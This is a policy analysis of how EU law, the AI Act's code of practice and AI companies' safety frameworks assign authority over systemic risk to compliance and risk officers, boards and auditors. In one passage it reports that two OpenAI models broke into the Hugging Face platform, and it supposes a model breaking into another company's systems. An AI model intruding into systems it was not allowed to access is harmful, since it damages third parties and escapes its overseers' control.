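The auditors' approach is partly defensible. Article 41 mostly requires arrangements, such as a reporting line and a yearly review, and documents are the natural evidence for those. Auditors also had no settled benchmarks in the first years. KPMG reports that where services lacked governance controls, auditors often moved from testing the company's own controls to substantive testing, which means examining the underlying evidence directly. Minutes have some value even if nobody reads them at the time, because the Commission can ask for them later.

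But FTI's remark about delays suggests that auditors can do more. How quickly a business responds to its own compliance officers is a fair sign of their standing, and an auditor can measure it. FTI seems to have noticed the delays during other work. An auditor who set out to study them could sample the officers' requests, record how long the business took to respond to each one and find out what it did in response.

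### Matters under investigation and X's change of auditor

Auditors often decline to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission is investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommended this in many cases. According to Albert, the group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

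FTI, by contrast, gave conclusions on obligations under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on managing systemic risk. X declined for the time being to carry out FTI's recommendations on the obligations under investigation, arguing that the rules were still uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

X then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on ten obligations under investigation. BDO said it could not identify all the relevant risks or design proper tests because it lacked documents setting out the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. It gave a negative overall opinion because of these gaps, but said the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments.

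Albert thinks X changed auditors to start afresh with one it could expect to withhold its opinion. That is plausible, since X and AliExpress were the only two of the 19 services to change auditors between the rounds, but it does not prove a motive. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it from time to time to protect independence. Article 41 was not among the obligations under investigation, so the industry's approach does not explain why BDO was more positive about the compliance function than FTI.

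The refusals do affect what anyone can learn about that function. BDO concluded that X's compliance officers were doing their job of ensuring that the company identified and reduced systemic risks, but it gave no conclusion on whether the company had done so. It could reach the first conclusion without the second because its test for the officers was whether X had given them the task.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives a more recent example. The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats the danger as coming from content made elsewhere. An effective compliance officer might well have objected. An auditor who follows the industry's approach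 may decline to judge the assessment until the investigation ends, and any appeals could add years.

The lawyer Daniel Holznagel has argued that the legal basis for these refusals is doubtful. The Commission had not formally addressed the question when Albert wrote, after the second round of reports appeared in late 2025.

### Has the Commission enforced Article 41?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings against any company under Article 41 or issued a decision based on it. In October 2023 it sent X a request for information about ten articles of the DSA, including Article 41, and X replied in two letters. Two years later the Commission fined X in what Peers calls its first non-compliance decision under the Act, but that decision relied only on Articles 25, 39 and 40.

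In its 2026 analysis, KPMG counted 58 requests for information to platforms and search engines, and 15 of the requests led to investigations. They mainly concerned systemic risks, recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors.

The Commission has sensible reasons for not bringing cases under Article 41. Proving that a compliance function lacks "sufficient authority" would take a lot of internal evidence and lead to a long argument about what the phrase means. If a company has failed to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can pursue that failure directly, and the public will care more about it. But without any cases, companies have no ruling on what the article requires. The lack of cases also doesn't show that compliance functions work well, since the Commission may not have looked at them closely.

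Once the European Commission has found a breach, it can hold a company to an auditor's recommendations. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for improving its advertising repository and researchers' access to data. An independent auditor will assess the changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations. In an ordinary yearly audit, a company can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. Pornhub, for example, has again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission could use this stricter kind of audit for a compliance function too, but only after finding a breach of Article 41.

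### What audits can establish about authority

Auditors are well placed to check the first two of the six tests of authority, on who can remove the officer and whom the officer reports to, because a charter and an organisation chart contain most of the information they need. But a rule that the board must approve a dismissal is untested until a chief executive tries to dismiss the officer, and neither FTI nor BDO described such a case at X.

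Information and resources are harder to check, but an auditor can look at records of refused data requests, budgets and vacant posts. BDO's published findings on X contain no figures for the compliance function's budget or staff, and FTI received no evidence on resources.

The audits provide the least information about whether a compliance officer can stop a launch and what happens when the company overrules the officer. Article 41 does not require companies to give the officer a veto or reply to the officer's warnings, so a company can pass the audit on every paragraph of the article even if its head of compliance has never delayed anything. To assess this authority, an auditor would need a record of the officer's objections and what the company did about each one. A record with no objections would still be ambiguous, because product teams may have accepted the officer's advice early on,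 or the officer may have given up objecting.

ChatGPT's provider should face its first audit within about a year. The auditor will have to decide whether a charter and board minutes are enough evidence that the compliance function has real authority, or whether to trace a few disputed product decisions from the first objection to the launch.

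## Whom does the AI Act's code of practice make responsible for systemic risk?

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the main duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft and attack. These duties fall on the provider as a company. Article 55 names no officer, committee or board, so a company that carries out the duties could meet its wording without putting anyone in particular in charge of risk.

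Recital 114 is the closest the AI Act comes to specifying who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It mentions "accountability and governance processes" as one way of managing that risk. The code of practice expands that phrase into a division of responsibilities within the company.

### The legal force of the code

A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the published safety chapter, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory kept every commitment and still broke the Act. Breaking a commitment is not automatically a breach of the Act, though it would be evidence against the company.

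The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, say the possible benefits of signing include fewer audits and easier information requests.

The drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. According to a 2025 policy brief from interface, a think tank, the Act's initial threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training would have caught about 33 models. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks because one company can have several such models.

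The code also affects companies that have not signed it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it informs how the Commission assesses their other ways of showing compliance. As a non-signatory, Meta does not need a chief risk officer of the kind the code describes, but it would presumably have to explain who does the equivalent work.

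### What the AI Office has enforced so far

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests under its new powers to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not yet in informal contact with it. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The enforcement steps publicly reported up to early December are questions and warnings, and none is known to concern Commitment 8.

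The Office would probably find it hard to order a company to reorganise its risk management, since its strongest powers concern the model and its availability. But it could secure such a change indirectly. Before ordering changes, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A company under pressure after an incident could, for instance, promise to give its risk officer direct access to the board.

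The Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small has to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

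### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 has three measures. Measure 8.1 divides up responsibility, Measure 8.2 covers resources and Measure 8.3 covers risk culture. The European Commission's October 2026 report on the commitment concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it needs the most clarification.

Under Measure 8.1, signatories must define four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must allocate these across five levels of the company:

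- the management body in its supervisory function, or "another suitable independent body";
- the management body in its executive function;
- the relevant operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as internal audit, if the company has any;
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if it has any.

Measure 8.1 also describes an example arrangement. A signatory that adopts it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, can presume that it has fulfilled the measure.

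| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | The board, above the three lines |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with operational managers below them | First line |
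| Support and monitoring | Helping with the company's risk processes and monitoring them, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | Reporting to the supervisory function or another suitable independent body on whether the processes are adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, supported by an audit function and, as appropriate, outside assurance | Third line |

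The separation between ownership and monitoring is the most important part of the model arrangement. An executive who runs research gains from a release, so that executive should not be the one who checks whether it is safe. The chief executive presumably cannot be the monitor either, because they are ultimately responsible for research and product development.

The monitor must also belong to the management body in its executive function, so a safety lead three levels below the chief executive would not fit the model arrangement. The drawback is that the monitor, though independent of research and product development, belongs to the group that sets release dates and usually answers to the same chief executive as its other members.

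The requirements are lighter for smaller companies. One member of the supervisory function can take on the oversight, and the supervisory function can review the risk processes itself from time to time instead of having an internal audit function. A small company needs at least one executive who supports and monitors risk management, but the rules for small companies do not repeat the ban on that person running research, so a start-up's chief scientist might be able to hold both jobs.

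### How closely the code follows Schuett's proposal

The model arrangement is very similar to the three lines that Schuett proposed for AI companies in 2023, though the code's drafters dropped the name. Schuett argued that this division would help companies find risks that nobody was covering, make their risk management more effective and let the board oversee executives better.

Reporting lines are the main difference. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance that draws on Schuett's work, suggests that the first line should report to the chief executive and the second line to the board or its risk committee. In the code, only the assurance role has a duty to inform the supervisory function. Measure 8.1 does not specify whom the monitoring executive reports to.

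The code also gives the monitor more of the practical work than the textbook three lines model does. In the textbook model, the first line assesses its own risks and the second line challenges the result. In the code's model arrangement, the monitoring executive's task includes "conducting risk assessments", while the owners manage the assessment process. The monitor therefore has first-hand knowledge, which answers a common complaint that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it. But the monitor also checks a process in which they did much of the work, so an outsider's view has to come from internal audit or an external evaluator.

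The owners are less suited to handling incident response. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the executives who run research or product development manage the response, and they probably have a large say in whether the incident is serious enough to report. Under the code, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A monitor who disagrees about how serious the breach is has very little time to persuade the executives.

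### How much room "as suitable" leaves

Only the model arrangement bans combining monitoring with research or product development. The main text of Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate the four responsibilities "as suitable" for their governance structure and organisational complexity. A company could give monitoring to its head of research and argue that nobody else there understands the models well enough. It would lose the presumption but would not automatically break the commitment.

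The argument would be weak for a large developer. Signatories accept that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and an executive who monitors their own department does not serve that aim well. The European Commission's report applies two principles of EU law here. Proportionality, which limits burdens to what is necessary, favours a small company that combines roles, while *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has practical effect, counts against a company with thousands of employees that does the same.

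The phrase "another suitable independent body" leaves a bigger gap. Such a body can take over oversight from the non-executive directors and receive the assurance reports. Measure 8.1 gives councils and boards as examples but does not specify who should appoint the members or what powers they need. The phrase makes sense for a company ultimately controlled by a trust or a non-profit, but on a broad reading it might also cover an advisory council of outside academics that meets twice a year.

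Company law usually gives non-executive directors some power over executives, such as the power to dismiss them or reject their plans, but an advisory council may have none. If a company replaces its risk committee with a council that has no such power, it will still have filled every role in the code's scheme, but the people who hear about a problem will be unable to make the executives act on it.

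### Resources, risk culture and the limits of an example

Measure 8.2 requires the management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. Those resources must include people, money, "access to information and knowledge" and computing power. Information is the most valuable of these, and Article 41 of the Digital Services Act gives compliance officers no express right to it.

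The code does not set minimum amounts of resources, and executives can still decide how to allocate them as long as the management bodies oversee the process. The AI Office can check some of these allocations because signatories must prepare a Model Report for it before releasing a model, describing the access and other resources their internal evaluation teams received. The Office should be able to tell, for example, if the team testing a model's hacking abilities had only a few days and a small share of the company's chips.

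Measure 8.3 is vaguer. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure's seven examples of a healthy culture include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action.

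Two of the seven examples of a healthy culture in Measure 8.3 concern whistleblowers. One is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The other is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Because these are only examples, signatories do not separately promise to do either. Dismissing a whistleblower would count against a signatory under Measure 8.3, but the code does not offer the dismissed employee a remedy.

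### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

Article 87 of the AI Act gives employees firmer protection by extending the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers staff whether or not their employer signed the code.

The directive, which takes effect through national laws, bans dismissal, demotion and other retaliation against workers who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. Workers can report to an authority without raising the matter internally first. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons. In general, the directive protects workers who go to the press only if an earlier report produced no adequate response in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authority would be futile or risk retaliation.

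The AI Office has set up its own reporting tool, which 高 describes as a safe and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

For a risk officer, the directive's main limitation is that it covers only actual or potential breaches of law, and a dangerous release may be lawful. Article 55 is so general that an employee may struggle to tell whether limited testing is a breach or only poor judgement. The code helps by giving the employee specific commitments to compare the company's conduct with. Its non-retaliation example is also broader than the directive in that it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone broke the law.

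Another problem is that much of the most advanced AI development takes place in the United States. It is doubtful whether a member state's employment law would help an engineer in California whose American employer fired them for writing to EU authorities.

Whistleblower protection is a last resort. It makes reporting a decision to the authorities safer, but gives the person who reports it no say in the decision.

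### The decision to go ahead

The code's strongest rule on releases is Measure 4.2, which is outside Commitment 8. Signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as holding back the release, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. The rule can apply long before customers see the product, during development or internal use.

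Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk tiers, usually levels of dangerous capability, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainties, such as whether tests have revealed everything a model can do. It must justify all of this in its safety framework.

Neither measure specifies who makes the determination. It could be the chief risk officer, the chief executive, a committee or the head of product. This omission weakens Commitment 8 considerably, because a company can allocate all four responsibilities exactly as the model arrangement suggests and still leave the most important decision to the executive who wants the release.

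Measure 7.2 makes up for some of this by requiring an explanation. In its Model Report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also say whether outsiders, such as governments, influenced the decision and how it took account of independent evaluators' findings.

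The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for proceeding. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model, but the Office learns the company's reasoning soon after the decision and can follow up with questions.

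Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The second claim seems too strong for companies that have signed the code. Besides providing the description under Measure 7.2, they must keep track of key decisions in their risk management under Measure 10.1 and give the Office that information if it asks. But Martino Lena is right that a company can describe how it approved a release without revealing that somebody chose to end the hacking tests a week early, so the Office would have to know what to ask for.

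The same problem affects what happens inside a company before the decision. GovAI found limited visibility into how providers escalate and respond to emerging findings about biological risks. A description of the final decision might not include a warning that never left the research department.

### What changed between the drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and revised each after comments from companies, civil society and others. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the resulting changes as substantial.

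The provisions on responsibility became more detailed from draft to draft. The first draft provided in fairly general terms for ownership of systemic risk at executive and board level. By the third draft, allocating responsibility was a separate commitment, with much of the structure it has in the final text.

The final version, by contrast, reduced protection against retaliation from a separate commitment to the last of the seven examples under Measure 8.3. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who took information about systemic risks to the authorities. The drafters may have thought that a separate promise added little once Article 87 applied, and a recital of the code confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect anyone's rights under the directive. Still, a promise covering reports of lawful but dangerous conduct would have given workers protection that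 the directive lacks.

The final text is also less specific about the safety framework, the document in which a company describes who is responsible for what. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* observes that the drafters cut detail on these frameworks and put more weight on general principles, and suggests that the Commission may hope companies will reach their own consensus. If they do, the standard will be set partly by the companies with the most to lose from a strong risk officer.

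### The six tests on the day of a release

At a signatory that has adopted the model arrangement in full, the chief risk officer might think the tests of a new AI model's hacking abilities are incomplete, while the chief executive wants to release the AI model that week.

**Appointment and removal.** The code has no rule on who appoints the chief risk officer and does not protect the officer from dismissal. Unless company law or the company's own rules provide otherwise, the chief executive can replace the officer at any time. Abolishing or shrinking the post quietly is harder, because the company's safety framework must describe how it allocates responsibility. The company must log what changed in each update and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted updated framework within five business days of approving it.

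As a member of the executive team, the officer can argue with the chief executive directly but has no right to take a disagreement to the non-executive directors, who are supposed to oversee the process. The head of internal audit has a clearer route to them, even though internal audit would normally review the release only afterwards.

The officer is in a strong position to obtain information. The company must provide access to it, and the model arrangement puts the officer in charge of conducting risk assessments. Refusing to show the officer the raw results of the hacking tests would be hard to reconcile with either.

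The officer can ask for another week of testing, citing the code's commitment on staff, money and computing power. The chief executive can reply that the resources were already appropriate. The code doesn't assign anyone to settle that dispute quickly, though the supervisory function could do so if told about it.

The officer cannot veto a release. Their best argument against it is that the company has not properly determined the risk to be acceptable, so going ahead would breach Measure 4.2. This argument works well if a required test was never run, but if the test was superficial, the chief executive can accept the result and declare the safety margin sufficient.

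A company can give its risk officer more power than this through its own procedures. Under the code, a framework or Model Report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's governance rules require. The company could include the risk officer's signature among those approvals and delay the release until the officer signs, but the code does not oblige it to.

A chief executive who overrules the risk officer does not have to give the officer written reasons or tell the non-executives about the objection. The company must describe to the AI Office how it decided to proceed, and an honest description of a contested decision ought to mention that the executive in charge of monitoring opposed it. However, Measure 7.2 expressly requires the company to explain how outside evaluators' input affected the decision, and it has no equivalent requirement for the company's own risk officer.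 The Office could fill this gap by asking every provider whether any senior person responsible for risk objected. A false or misleading answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine, as Cornelißen notes, so companies would have reason to answer carefully.

### Is the flexibility justified?

There are good reasons not to prescribe one structure. AI developers include start-ups, divisions of very large technology groups and companies controlled by non-profits. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that the code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures might already conflict with companies' processes and ways of assigning responsibility. Forcing a company to create a second set of committees beside a working one could make it less clear who is responsible.

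The law also limited what the drafters could put in the code. Article 55 does not mention risk officers, so a code that gave a risk officer a veto could have looked like new legislation by appointed experts. And because the code is voluntary, each demanding rule gave companies another reason not to sign. A signatory with a moderately strong risk officer and a duty to report to the AI Office may well be safer than a non-signatory that has negotiated its own arrangement.

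Requiring the whole industry to use one version of the three lines model would also be hard to defend, because there is so little evidence that the model reduces risk.

These arguments justify flexibility about which committee oversees risk or what the risk officer's title is, but they are much less convincing on the officer's protection. Almost any company could let the officer speak to the non-executives before a disputed release, and require their approval for the officer's dismissal, without creating a new committee. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar rules on companies as different as a search engine and a webcam site, though it gives the final say to the management body as a whole.

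The code's flexibility is also most useful to companies that would prefer a weak risk officer. Such a company can adopt the model arrangement in full and still keep the officer away from the board and leave the release decision with the head of product. The wording matters less for a company that takes risk seriously, which can go beyond the model arrangement and probably would have done so without a code.

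## How have AI companies divided responsibility for risk?

Most leading AI developers have written down who approves the release of a risky model. Few have promised that a senior person outside research and product development will check that decision, and none is known to give such a person the protection from dismissal that banking law gives a chief risk officer.

The main evidence is the companies' safety frameworks, in which each company describes its own procedures. These documents change quickly; Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

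### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, receives reports that staff have broken it, and settles questions about its meaning.

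Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones every three to six months. Specialists inside the company draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism, then together make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

On a natural reading of the policy, the chief executive cannot approve a report without the officer's agreement. Neither Article 41 of the DSA nor Commitment 8 of the code gives anyone that power. But the policy has no procedure for disagreements between the two, so a dispute would not automatically go to the board. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or stop the chief executive from replacing one who refuses to sign.

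The policy does not bar the officer from running research either. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If Kaplan still holds both jobs, Anthropic falls outside the code's model arrangement, under which the executive who monitors risk may not be responsible for research. Anthropic's choice has some merit, since a founder who understands the models is hard to mislead and awkward to dismiss. But a chief science officer who delays a model also delays their colleagues' work, and perhaps their own.

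### What the board and the Trust hear

Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. This rule is useful because the directors see what the critics wrote as well as what the executives concluded. Its weakness is that the directors normally read the objections after the decision, and since Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, a model may have been released months earlier.

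The board and the Trust must approve a report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. A marginal risk argument is that a company's models add little to the danger because competitors' models already pose it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. The trigger seems well chosen, since a company in a race will find this argument very tempting. However, the executives who write the case have a lot of influence over whether marginal risk appears to play a major role in it.

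Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

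That may be right as strategy, but it probably weakens the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the old policy, the officer could object that a required safeguard was missing, which is close to a question of fact. Now the officer will more often have to argue that a model's benefits do not justify its risks, and the chief executive can weigh them differently.

Other changes in 2026 strengthened oversight. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 3.2 gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Anthropic must carry out any review the Trust requests, though the review may be private. Otherwise, an outside review is required only if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

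Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the recipients. The board receives a quarterly update on all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports and could challenge a misleading one.

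About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review explicitly excludes whether the outcomes were good, and this was also the main limitation of the DSA audits. For example, a reviewer could confirm that the officer approved every decision without asking whether the officer had ever rejected a proposal.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's executives?

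The Trust's main power is over the board. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in November. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chair.

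A body that can appoint most of a board's directors may still not control its decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's board had seven seats in October, before the share sale. The Trust could fill four, but one of those was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, the chief executive's casting vote would have decided the matter.

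Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. These are one commentator's judgements, but they matter for the code because Anthropic might want to rely on the Trust as "another suitable independent body" for overseeing systemic risk. The Trust fits that phrase far better than an advisory council would, since it can replace directors.

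On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is costly for a newly listed company, and it shows that Anthropic's executives will hold models back. But it leaves unclear whether a risk officer or the Trust could impose a pause on an unwilling chief executive.

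### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) divides responsibility for risk among an advisory group, the chief executive and the board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

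The advisory group makes some decisions itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a passage under which the group approves the company's "threat models", its accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. This gives the group influence over what the company tests for, but not over the release. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the leadership could decide without the group's participation.

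OpenAI's board committee looks stronger than its risk officers. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Few risk committees have such an explicit power over a product. But the committee can use this power only if it learns of a problem before the release, and it depends on executives for most of what it learns.

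OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the decision last. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. A risk officer who counts on the board's support should bear in mind that the board itself needs support from employees and investors.

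### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had internal councils approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. One was the AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Before a general release, an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety argument adequate. A council can be harder to pressure than a single officer, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework who sits on the council, whether research leaders outnumber the other members, or who may overrule it.

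Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision on a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive a recommendation and test results from before and after safeguards are applied. The company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the process. On paper, the framework separates the person who approves a model from the people who built it, which is the main purpose of the code's suggested arrangement. However, the executives could delegate the decision to someone more junior.

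xAI promised least. In August 2025 it wrote that it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Naming an owner for each risk is sensible, but in the language of the code it covers ownership only, with no executive to monitor the owners. METR also found that xAI's policy had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had both.

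### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison of these documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement.

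Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Results for independent oversight were worse, with a median score of 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

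Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Imaginary company with every best practice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

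The gap is widest for risk governance, which covers who decides, who advises, who audits and what the board oversees. Stelling and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that companies can borrow governance from other industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to analyse some risks from AI. If so, most companies could have good governance but have not adopted it. At least one competitor has already shown that each element is possible, which weakens the argument that risk officers and audits are premature for such a young industry.

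The study acknowledges an important limit, which is that it scored written commitments. A company that ignored an excellent document would score well, while one with a powerful risk officer but a vague document would score badly. The study also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement.

A score of 0% for internal audit means that a company has not promised to have its auditors review its most dangerous models. The company may still have auditors, since Schuett found that the big technology companies all seem to have internal audit, and several of them are among the twelve. But without such a promise, auditors who are already busy with financial and security work may never review those models.

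The findings also depend heavily on the standard used. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve policies in December 2025, but it recorded only whether a policy contained any such provision. SaferAI compared the detail with what a nuclear operator or a bank might promise. A company that mentions oversight in one sentence can therefore meet METR's standard and still fall short of SaferAI's.

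The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its 75% refers to an older text. The new version keeps the officer's post. The Trust's new powers might raise the governance score, but the looser commitments on acceptable risk might lower scores elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The other eleven scores also describe documents from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of the industry's starting point than of any company's current commitments.

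Vague wording may be partly a response to the law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a legal department will prefer "may consider pausing" to "will pause unless the risk officer agrees". The EU's code encourages more specific wording, because the AI Office can ask for detail that the public never sees.

### What a written allocation looks like

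METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the code. It is the clearest illustration of how a company could turn Commitment 8 into instructions for particular people, though METR does not recommend it as sufficient to keep risks acceptable.

| Responsibility | METR's example | Anthropic's policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
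| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body that meets at least quarterly and has enough expertise in risk | The board and the Trust, which usually receive Risk Reports after the executives approve them |
| Ownership | The head of research or product, with named operational managers below | No separate owner; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or vice-president of safety who does not run research or product development | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who may also run research |
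| Assurance | A head of internal audit who reports directly to the board, with outside auditors | Regular internal reviews, a roughly yearly outside check of procedure, and some outside reviews of Risk Reports |

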